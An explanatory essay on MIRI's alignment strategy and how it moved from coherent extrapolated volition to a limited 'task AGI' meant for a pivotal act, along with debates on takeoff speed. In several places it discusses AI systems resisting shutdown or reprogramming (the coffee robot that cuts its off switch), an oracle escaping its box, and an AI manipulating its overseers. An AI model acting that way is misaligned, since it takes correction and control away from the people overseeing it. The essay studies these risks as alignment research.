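# Enough alignment for a pivotal act: the limited AI system that theory-first research was meant to make possible

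## Background: alignment, takeoff and theory-first research

In the 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, came to aim for a deliberately limited kind of safe AI. They doubted that anyone could write down everything people value before the first very capable machine was built. They hoped instead that such a machine could safely do one bounded job that would end the danger from all other AI projects. The plan rests on ideas about how advanced AI would behave, how quickly it would arrive, and what researchers could work out mathematically beforehand.

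### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to reason and plan across most domains about as well as people, or better. A chess program is not an AGI because it can only play chess. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, largely because of the hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and played it better than any human after three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example is better evidence about how fast AI can learn where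 practice is easy than about science or politics.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the problem similarly, as creating agents that behave as the user intends. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used a more demanding definition, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. An AI could meet the first definition but not the second by doing exactly what its operators ask when they ask for something terrible. It could also do what they ask on a narrow job even though nobody has settled what is beneficial in general, and MIRI's limited aim depends on that second possibility.

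The standard worry about building an AI system first and fixing its faults later is that the system may have a reason to resist the fix. This worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Imagine a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Its owner forgot to add that it should not shove people out of the queue, and when she sees it shoving, she reaches for the off switch. Suppose the robot expects to deliver the coffee 90 times in 100 if the switch works, and 99 times in 100 if it first cuts the wire. Cutting the wire then serves its goal better. The robot also has a reason to resist reprogramming, even to correct a small mistake in its goal, because a robot with a new goal will not fetch the coffee either.

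An AI system could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this as a game between a human who can press the switch and a robot that can disable it. A robot that takes its goal for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure what the human values has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the human reaching for it is evidence that something has gone wrong. A designer may therefore be able to reduce resistance by making the robot uncertain about its goal. Researchers call the disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown "corrigibility".

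*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) states that the argument applies only to a system "well described as trying to achieve some goal". How far real systems fit that description is an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It also notes that since January 2025 models have shown more advanced planning and more ability to undermine oversight.

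### How fast, and how local

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond people. People argue about whether it will be fast or slow, and they often mean different things by those words. A fast takeoff happens too quickly for society to react. A gradual takeoff usually means that AI transforms the world over years, through many systems of similar strength. That usage combines how long the change takes with how many projects share in it. A takeoff is local if one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, however long that takes. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* accordingly treats the speed of growth and the spread of capabilities as separate variables, and either a fast or a slow takeoff could be local or shared among many projects.

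Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described a takeoff that is fast and local. For example, one laboratory's system might reach the level of a good AI researcher on Monday and spend the week improving its own software. By Friday no company or government could control it, and the nearest rival would still have last month's model. Yudkowsky first proposed self-improvement as the mechanism, but according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he later suggested that the scenario did not need it.

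The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the point, expected something fast without being local. In his picture firms everywhere run software emulations of human brains, and world output doubles on a timescale of months. If it doubled every four months, a law that took a year to pass would reach an economy eight times the size of the one its drafters had in mind. Yet no single project outstrips everyone else. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted takeoffs by clock time, would call months "moderate" and reserve "fast" for minutes, hours or days. By the standards of a legislature, months are fast enough.)

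Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be fast. A slow takeoff with many competitors is the gradual, distributed case. AI systems from a dozen companies take over bookkeeping, then programming, then laboratory work. Each year's systems are somewhat better than the last, and the leading company may fall to second place within months.

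People tend to forget the gradual and local case. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a wiki, includes a row for it. In this scenario, AI changes the world well before any critical threshold and there is no sudden jump, but one project still gets massively ahead, either by investing more or by turning a small lead into a large one. Compounding is enough to produce this. Suppose two projects start level, and the ability of one project's AI doubles every six months while the other's doubles every eight. After four years of smooth growth, the first has grown 256-fold and the second 64-fold, so the leader is four times ahead.

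People have a decent reason for treating the two questions as one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end with many powerful systems, because commercial developers would license out copies and competitors would have time to catch up. This is only a tendency, and the compounding example shows how it could fail. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, now prefers to ask whether takeoff will be concentrated in one organisation or distributed over many. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, which quotes him, also describes this question as very important, but says that discussions of concentration are themselves unclear.

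The faster a takeoff is, the fewer chances developers have to fix problems in their systems. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its safeguards. Developers find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version, and in a slow takeoff they could keep doing so. Locality affects who can act. A project far ahead of everyone else might do something, good or bad, that nobody could prevent. A project with twenty close rivals probably could not, and making its own system safe would not change theirs.

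### MIRI and theory-first research

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, he realised within about three years that aligning such an AI would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics. It was small for its ambitions, with a budget of roughly $1.9 million in 2017. According to MIRI (2025), technical research remained its main focus until about 2022. It has since turned to public warning and policy, and it now wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2014 agenda with Benya Fallenstein, is its president.

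Theory-first research is alignment work that seeks a mathematical understanding of reasoning and agency before anyone builds powerful systems. MIRI's programme of this kind goes by the name agent foundations, after the title that MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced in a later update, to tell the agenda apart from a second one. Four of its six topics make up what Soares and Fallenstein called highly reliable agent design:

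- world-models for an agent that is itself part of the world it models;
- decision theory, the study of idealised procedures for choosing;
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about facts that follow from what one knows but are too costly to compute;
- reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner, which raises problems of self-reference.

The other two topics concern agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and agents that learn what to value.

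To find problems worth working on, MIRI asked what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". It used chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. No real computer can search the whole tree, and Deep Blue, which arrived 46 years after Shannon's paper and beat the world champion, did not attempt to. But the builders of practical programs still needed to understand the ideal method they were approximating.

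MIRI's own test case was a computer the size of Jupiter whose only instruction was to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to maximise a score received through a channel that nobody could tamper with, the programmers would know in principle what to do. The machine would treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about its surroundings, discard those that contradicted its observations, and give more weight to the simpler ones that remained. It would then take whatever actions these hypotheses predicted would bring the highest score. But the machine does not receive the amount of diamond as a score. It has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the right bonds between them, and hypotheses of this kind provide only predictions, with no way to look inside them. It must also still recognise diamond if it learns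 that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons and its description of the world changes. MIRI's point was that nobody could write this program, even with unlimited computing power, because a necessary concept was missing.

Most engineers learn by building something, watching it fail and improving the next version, rather than by starting with theory. MIRI accepted that testing was essential but thought it was not enough. Its favourite evidence was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by trial and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of oscillating by itself. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

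The story can also be used to argue against theory-first research. Bird and Layzell learned about the radio by building the device, and it did them no harm. One reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* similarly objected that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The oscillator example alone is not enough to answer this objection. MIRI also needs the premise that people might not get a chance to repair a failure in a very capable system, which comes from the coffee robot example and the prospect of a fast takeoff.

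Even so, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to focus first on just the theoretical understanding needed to build "a minimal reliable generally intelligent system". If people could trust that system enough, it might then help with the rest of the work.

### Enough alignment for one task

Suppose the first powerful AI system cannot be corrected once it is running, and rivals will soon have systems of their own. Its makers then need to align it only well enough to carry out one task that removes the danger, after which people can take their time over everything else. This smaller goal remains once the alternatives are ruled out. The makers cannot plan on fixing the system afterwards; MIRI (2017) did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years. Leaving it idle does not help, because a lead is temporary and the next project may take less care. They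 could give the system a complete account of what is good and let it run the future, but MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to lock in such an account would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

Four terms recur in this argument. The acute risk period is the time when some project could cause a global catastrophe by building unaligned AGI. A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, here by ending that period. A sovereign is an AI that acts on its own in the world to pursue long-term goals. A task AGI, which Bostrom called a genie, carries out human orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish with bounded effort.

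A task AGI might have required most of agent foundations, only part of it, or mainly work that was never on the agenda. It is also unclear whether aiming for a pivotal act makes sense in a gradual takeoff. Many projects would then have similar capabilities and years to test and repair their systems, so the makers of any one system might have no single act available that would end the danger, and might not need one.

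## Before 2014: why a fast, local takeoff made the first system decisive

MIRI first aimed to build a "Friendly AI" rather than a limited system. This machine would improve its own intelligence far beyond the human level, keep good goals while doing so, and then act for humanity as a whole. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to set such a machine running before anyone else hastily built a self-improving AI without good goals.

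### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems: keeping the AI's goal intact while the AI rewrites itself, choosing a goal worth pursuing, and finding a way to specify goals that doesn't lead the AI to wipe out humanity by accident. He thought the third was the hardest. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal.

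He explained "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to everyone and to every subject. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they do not.

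To find this out, the AI would have to model each person's mind in as much detail as the later steps need. It would then work out what that person would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year, or growing up for another fifty. People form their opinions in company, so it would also have to predict how billions of them would influence one another. It would need to know how far to trust its own predictions, and Yudkowsky suggested three measures for this:

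- spread, or how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is;
- muddle, or how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not;
- distance, or how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now.

The procedure combines wishes according to how strong and clear they are, as well as how many people hold them. A mild, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would first use the result to determine what humanity would like to run in place of this procedure. This might be a different kind of program, or no AI at all.

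Tarleton's later report with the same main title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), presented the idea as a way to avoid programming any particular moral theory into a machine. This spares the programmers much philosophical work. Yudkowsky also said that they need not get the procedure exactly right the first time, since a satisfactory version could find a better one.

But a satisfactory version is still hard to achieve. The procedure might confuse what people would say after honest reflection with what they would say after flattery. The AI would then consult the flattered versions of people about which procedure they prefer, and they may well approve of the mistake. Omissions are also dangerous. Yudkowsky pictured human psychology as hundreds of separate drives, and an AI that respected only ten of them might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty.

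The programmers would also have to give up control of the AI at some point. Until then, they could refuse to proceed, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but they could not adjust the outcome to their taste. Afterward, they would have no special role. CEV therefore demands something close to complete alignment, because by the time they gave up control, the AI would need to be right, or able to correct itself, about nearly everything people care about.

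### The argument about speed

The expectation of a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". For Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the open question was how much more intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself.

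He started with a simpler process, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes until Fermi shut it down. As Fermi understood before he began, it grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and completed the same 14 doublings in 1.4 seconds.

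The nuclear pile helps separate two questions that people confuse, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as an argument by analogy. One is whether each round of improvement yields more than enough to produce the next, and the other is how long a round takes. An AI that needs new chip factories can grow only as fast as they are built, while one that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on more servers, can grow without waiting for them.

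The evidence on returns pointed both ways. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power produces only a steady rise in its rating. If all research worked that way, self-improvement would soon stall. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, and a self-improving AI would look for better algorithms. Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion came from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to get exponentially harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is at best indirect evidence about what engineers or AIs would find.

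Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky presented his 2013 report as a more compact successor to that debate. It includes a case for gradual, spread-out progress that he attributed to Hanson, though he warned that Hanson had not confirmed it as fair.

On this view, the world is already full of clever agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, which has produced roughly exponential growth for many decades. Replacing human brains with computers gives no reason to expect anything different. A single AI is also small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time most improvements to AI would come from the rest of the world rather than from one AI improving itself. The first AIs would be too expensive to do much of the world's thinking, but they would do more as they became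 cheaper, and growth would speed up without a jump.

Yudkowsky replied that human growth is a poor guide because people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers made people richer but left their neurons as slow as before, while an AI could use its gains to build itself a larger and faster mind.

I think this is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than people have, but a weaker reason to expect one AI to get far ahead of the others. That depends on where the improvements come from. An AI that designs its own successor in private keeps what it learns, but if it improves by using chips, data and software from many suppliers, its rivals can buy them too.

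### From speed to locality

A simple equation shows what is at stake:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the AI's intelligence, treated as a single number, and t is time in years. The constant c sets the pace, and the exponent k determines how the rate of improvement changes as the AI gets smarter. (This k is not the pile's multiplication factor. A constant factor above one gives ordinary exponential growth, which is the case k = 1.)

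Suppose c is 1 per year and I starts at 1. If k = 1, then I = e^t, and intelligence doubles about every eight months indefinitely. If k = 1.5, dividing both sides by I^1.5 and integrating gives 2 − 2/√I = t, or I = 4/(2 − t)². The denominator reaches zero at t = 2, so intelligence becomes infinite after two years. If k = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

| Years from start | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
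|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

After a year the three curves are still fairly close, and someone with noisy measurements might not be able to tell them apart. An exponent above 1 does not guarantee a fast takeoff. With k = 1.1 the curve takes ten years to go to infinity, and after two years it has reached only 9.3, compared with 7.4 for exponential growth.

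Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail before the two years are up. It holds c and k fixed from the human level to far beyond it, and it leaves out the time needed to make chips, generate electricity and run experiments. It also assumes that all improvement comes from I itself. If Hanson's side is right about where improvement comes from, I has to stand for all the AI in the world economy. An explosion could then happen without any single project being ahead.

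Speed can make a takeoff local because faster growth turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, with one three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(1/4), or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. If it doubles every week, three months allows 13 doublings, and the leader is 8,192 times as capable.

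When growth accelerates, the gap widens even if no one slows down. On the k = 1.5 curve, a three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.3 at the start and about 12 when the leader reaches year 1.9.

The first project's advantage therefore depends on how many doublings its lead spans. Two projects a day apart would differ by only 10 per cent even if capability doubled every week. The calculation also assumes that the second project cannot copy, buy or steal what the first has learned. A factor of 8,000 in "capability" does not translate directly into power over the world, though it is hard to see how a rival would compete against it.

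### One attempt, and the first move

Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that plans to restrain an AI after the fact would probably fail in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine the outcome. The makers of that AI would therefore get one attempt, but they could act before anyone else had a comparable machine.

That year Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, defended their strategy to three critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) released the following January, Yudkowsky says that civilisation was not dealing with the problem by itself, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project thirty years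 later with results that would make its system safe. In his view, the successful project did not have to be MIRI's own, but it had to work with safety in mind from the start.

Yudkowsky said he would have been much more optimistic if he had expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, that people could plot on a chart. He expected a sudden jump instead, and he thought tests before the jump would be poor evidence of how an AI would behave after it. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile might pass 10,000 tests while its only way to do that is to make them happy. Once it could produce smiles directly, it would stop trying to make people happy.

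Amodei and Steinhardt thought this machine was strangely brittle. It would need a detailed model of what makes people happy in order to make them smile, so they asked why its goal would be so crude. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference perfectly well, and that the programmers would have misunderstood the AI. A false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, which the AI can notice and correct, but nothing comparable happens when a goal is wrong.

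I think that is a sound reply to Amodei and Steinhardt, but it does not fully answer Karnofsky's objection. Karnofsky agreed that the problem was extremely hard, but he doubted that anyone would have to give an AI a goal for the whole world without many chances to test and learn first. He thought researchers would do better to wait until they could experiment on a real AI. If takeoff is gradual, he is right that they will get that chance, so much of the disagreement about method was a disagreement about takeoff.

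Muehlhauser also asked how a team at a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI of any kind, an objection he called "quite a reasonable one". Yudkowsky replied that he did not think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it. His reply explains why he kept working, but not how MIRI or a similar group would build a Friendly AI first.

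### A sovereign or a smaller task

If the argument about takeoff is correct, a careful project that builds the first system could use its lead in either of two ways. It could start a sovereign that pursues CEV, or it could have its AI end the danger from other projects and stop there. Both plans fail if another project builds the first system.

A short lead favours the smaller task. A project with a three-month lead is unlikely to work out in that time what all of humanity would want on reflection. By 2013 Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal for aligning an AI with those wishes, as "kind of already off to the side" because it was too difficult at the time.

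The case for a sovereign was partly about who would be in charge. In 2004 Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and CEV was supposed to keep them from deciding what the AI should do. An AI that carries out their orders would leave that decision to them, and in a local takeoff nobody else would be strong enough to stop them.

It is also unclear how much work the smaller task would save. In a 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky guessed offhand that specifying how the AI should arrive at its values was 10 per cent of the job, and that the other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so that this specification kept working as the AI improved itself. If he was roughly right, dropping CEV would save about a tenth of the effort, unless the limited AI could also do without most of the self-improvement.

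The two plans overlapped. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" rather than run things for ever. In 2013 he thought it plausible that a project's developers would reach a stage where they basically knew what CEV looked like but did not trust themselves to get it right on the first try. They would then weaken the design and put people in the loop. He thought they should use such an AI to get out of that precarious position, not to optimise the galaxy, which is already close to the idea of a limited AI with one job. But he did not think human supervision solved the basic problem. If the developers did not know what ideal they were approximating, he expected the AI to manipulate the people who were supposed to check it.

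## 2014 to 2016: from an AI that runs the future to one that performs a task

In 2013 Yudkowsky thought developers might fall back on a limited AI if they did not trust their own version of CEV. Over the next three years, building a limited AI became a plan in its own right. Bostrom supplied the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky adapted it on Arbital, a website where he published articles explaining much of his thinking about alignment. By the spring of 2016, MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on this kind of AI, according to Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016).

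### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom sorted superintelligent systems by the role they would play. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own over the long term. (He also discussed tools, meaning software that does not pursue goals at all, but he doubted that a generally intelligent system would stay that way.)

Suppose people want a cure for a disease. They could ask an oracle for a drug's formula, have chemists check it, and make the drug themselves. They could order a genie to produce the drug, and it would run the laboratories and stop when it had finished. A sovereign might start on the disease without any order, because it had worked out that doing so was good, and then go on to whatever it thought should come next.

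The types differ less than this suggests, because each can imitate the others. An oracle could write the source code for a genie, and a sovereign could have the goal of obeying whatever commands people would have given a genie. Bostrom concluded that they differ mainly in which safety precautions their makers can use. The makers can box an oracle by cutting it off from the world except for one narrow channel for its answers. They cannot do much of this to a genie, which has to act in the world to be useful. They also cannot rely on ordering a genie to stop, because it will ignore the new command if carrying out the previous one has become its final goal.

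Boxing does not make an oracle harmless either. *Superintelligence 15*, a December 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, quotes Yudkowsky's older argument that even a question-answering machine needs goals, because it has to decide what information to gather, which lines of thought to follow and how to improve its own code. If people follow an oracle's plan, a bad plan can do as much damage as a bad genie.

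Bostrom called genies a compromise between an oracle and a sovereign, and not necessarily a good one. A genie is harder to box than an oracle, and it gives enormous power to whoever commands it, which a well-designed sovereign would not. Yudkowsky chose the genie anyway, but defined it more narrowly.

### The genie as a task AGI

Bostrom's genie pauses between commands, but his definition allows commands it could work on forever, such as "paint as many cars pink as you can." Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* rules these out by requiring that each command be achievable with bounded effort, such as painting one particular car pink.

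Yudkowsky gave four reasons why a task AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. One is that it can ask its users questions before and during the task. For example, an AI told to clear a building site could ask whether a shed it finds there is rubbish. This only helps if the AI notices that there is something to ask about. *Superintelligence 15* describes a similar problem with having an AI preview its plans. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the AI has to choose which details to mention. It must know enough about people's values to pick out the details they might hate, but be unsure whether they would hate them. An AI that is wrong about their values may leave those details out.

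The makers of a task AGI can also limit its power. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, since more intelligence helps with almost any open-ended goal, but a task AGI only has to be capable enough for its task. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a "behaviorist genie", which is allowed to know a great deal about physics and materials but to model human minds only in very limited ways. It might design remarkable devices and still be poor at manipulating its operators. Yudkowsky did not claim that a task AGI would stay limited on its own. A bounded task makes the limits possible, but the makers still have to find a way to impose them.

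A task also comes to an end. An AI that scores one point for every pink car in the world has a reason to acquire more paint, factories and cars, because the millionth pink car is worth as much as the first. If it scores one point only if a particular car is pink by Friday, it gains nothing from painting a second car. But it could still use vast resources to raise its chance of success from 99 per cent to 99.9999. Yudkowsky therefore also wanted it to try less hard ("mild optimization") and to avoid side effects ("low impact").

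Finally, the users have less to specify. Explaining to an AI what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients or doing other harm would be difficult, but it might be easier than explaining everything that people value. The AI would not need to work out whether longer lives are good for society, because the people who chose the task would already have decided that. They would therefore have to choose well, and they would also face the temptation to misuse a task AGI for as long as they had it.

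Yudkowsky estimated that aiming for a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the comments under the article, he gave a probability of more than 50 per cent that a sovereign is much harder to build, and much harder to know one has built. He also gave some probability to the opposite case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies and to keep doing it as it changes. A sovereign would then be only about 1 per cent more work than a task AGI. His offhand guess from 2013 was closer to this second case. If that guess was right, a task AGI would have to save effort mainly by being less powerful.

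Yudkowsky nevertheless advised people to think about sovereigns first. Someone who starts with a task AGI may drop a problem too early because it does not seem to apply. The designer of a car-painting machine, for example, might never ask what happens when the machine rewrites its own code. Designers have to face every problem if they start with a sovereign, and they can then check which ones a particular task AGI makes easier. On this view, work that MIRI had begun with a sovereign in mind could still be useful for a task AGI.

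### What counts as a pivotal act

It is trivial to build an AI that is safe because it does nothing important. Yudkowsky's examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A limited AI was worth building only if its task would change humanity's prospects, and he called such a task a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, an essay about the term, quotes his definition of pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

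He made this a guarded term, meaning that he asked people not to stretch it, because he expected them to be tempted. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and a researcher knows she can finish a paper on how self-driving lorries will put drivers out of work. She could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step is somewhat plausible, so the paper is "relevant" to extinction. But it is one of thousands of small contributions to growth, and growth is one of many influences on whether countries get along. Almost anything would qualify by that standard, and the funder would end up paying for work that universities were going to do anyway.

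Yudkowsky also compared the future to a deck of cards dealt until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. A card that makes the dealer 1 per cent slower changes nothing important, since the same ace will arrive a little later. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 per cent to 90 per cent is pivotal. A joker that prevents any ace from ever being drawn would also change everything, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 per cent to 51 per cent is not pivotal, though he thought it highly desirable.

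That last case shows a drawback of the strict definition. If a hundred people each reduced the risk by half a percentage point, they would together have done something enormous, but none of them would have performed a pivotal act. The definition is reasonable for choosing the job of a single AI whose makers expect to use it once, but less suitable as a general test of which work on AI is worth doing, especially if safety comes from many modest improvements.

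Yudkowsky at first applied "pivotal" to catastrophes as well as successes, so an AI that destroyed the world would have caused a pivotal event. This left researchers without a convenient word for the good events. By late 2021 they used "pivotal act" only for events that secure a good outcome for humanity or make one far more likely, and called the bad ones existential catastrophes. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the original write-up to 2015, but its author began to hear the term only in 2020, and it spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Many people seem to have picked it up from context, and some used it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years. Such a delay qualifies only if someone also has a way to use those years to reach a lasting solution.

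### A theorem prover and fifty researchers

Yudkowsky tested the definition on an oracle. In his dialogue, two characters look for ways an untrusted oracle could escape from its box, and they tighten the restrictions each time they find one. In the end, the oracle can only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so nobody reads anything the oracle wrote, and its operators learn only whether it proved the theorem.

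This machine may well be safe, but nobody saw an obvious way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. It would help mathematics, and mathematics might help alignment research, but that is the same kind of argument as the one about lorry drivers. Other AI projects would carry on as before. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might think of a brilliant use for the oracle, and wrote that MIRI would then treat it as a high priority.

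His example of an act that passes the test begins with a behaviorist genie that can build machines at the molecular scale. Its users order it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, quickly and with as little error as possible. The genie must do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The users then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times the normal speed of human thought.

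In one calendar month, each of the fifty uploaded researchers would have about 830 years to work on alignment, or more than 41,000 years combined. The three-month lead, which looked far too short for working out what humanity would want on reflection, would give each of them 2,500 years. They might still fail, so uploading them would not be enough to save the world, but Yudkowsky counted it as pivotal because they would no longer be racing anyone. There would be no uploads without the genie, whereas the theorem prover would add to a subject that already has many other contributors.

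The speed would be less helpful for experiments. An hour spent training a small AI on an ordinary computer would feel like almost fourteen months to the researchers. They would make most of their progress by thinking, so the scheme suits people who already believe that alignment is mainly a theoretical problem.

The order to upload fifty people also demands a lot of the genie, which must know almost nothing about minds and still produce accurate copies of them. Arbital lists this problem, which it calls faithful simulation, among the open problems of task AGI. The problem is how to specify a copy accurate enough that the person does not come out psychotic. The order is much shorter than a description of everything humans value, but a mistake in carrying it out could be just as hard to notice.

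These examples led Yudkowsky to ask which pivotal act an AI could perform while lacking other abilities that would make it much less safe to build. He did not think the answer was obvious, because most tasks that matter seem to need general intelligence, and many can require an arbitrarily complicated account of what people want. The theorem prover is fairly safe but has no pivotal use, while the upload genie has a pivotal use but needs abilities that would make it dangerous if its goals were wrong.

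### Christiano's objection

Christiano doubted that it made sense to aim for a genie. He was working on "act-based agents", which learn what a person would want them to do next instead of pursuing long-term goals of their own. In the comments on Arbital, he proposed a way to turn any genie into such an agent.

Christiano considered a genie that is safe as long as it consults its user, and an otherwise identical "pseudo-genie" that usually predicts what the user would say and acts on that prediction. With some small probability, it asks her instead. His weaker claim was that the pseudo-genie can cause a catastrophe only if it mispredicts the user or if the original genie would have caused one too. His stronger claim was that, if the user behaves sensibly, the misprediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, in which the AI suspects that it is in a simulation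 and that a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user.

He did not expect the mispredictions to be deadly. An AI that slightly misjudges its user will do things she does not quite want, as any assistant might. For such an error to kill her, the AI would have to predict that she would give instructions that lead to her death, and even a crude model of a person should avoid that mistake. He also thought that an ordinary genie would need a good model of its user anyway, because he saw no way to carry out an order carefully without predicting what she would regard as harm.

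If he was right, the real genie gains little safety from asking, and it needs a person for every decision of any importance. That person may need advice from other genies, which need instructions too. Suppose each decision requires advice from ten genies, and each piece of advice requires a human decision of the same kind. After three rounds, one decision has become more than a thousand. Christiano thought this would put a genie at an "incredible disadvantage" against AIs that did not wait for people. *Superintelligence 15* likewise warns that the burden of oversight might keep well-supervised AIs from competing, especially if the oversight mostly prevents unlikely disasters.

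This objection matters most when there are competitors. Christiano had more in mind a company that wants to sell its AI in a crowded market, where a slow machine would lose to faster ones. A task AGI was a plan for a project that is far ahead and has one job to do. Such a project can use a slow machine, as long as it finishes before anyone catches up.

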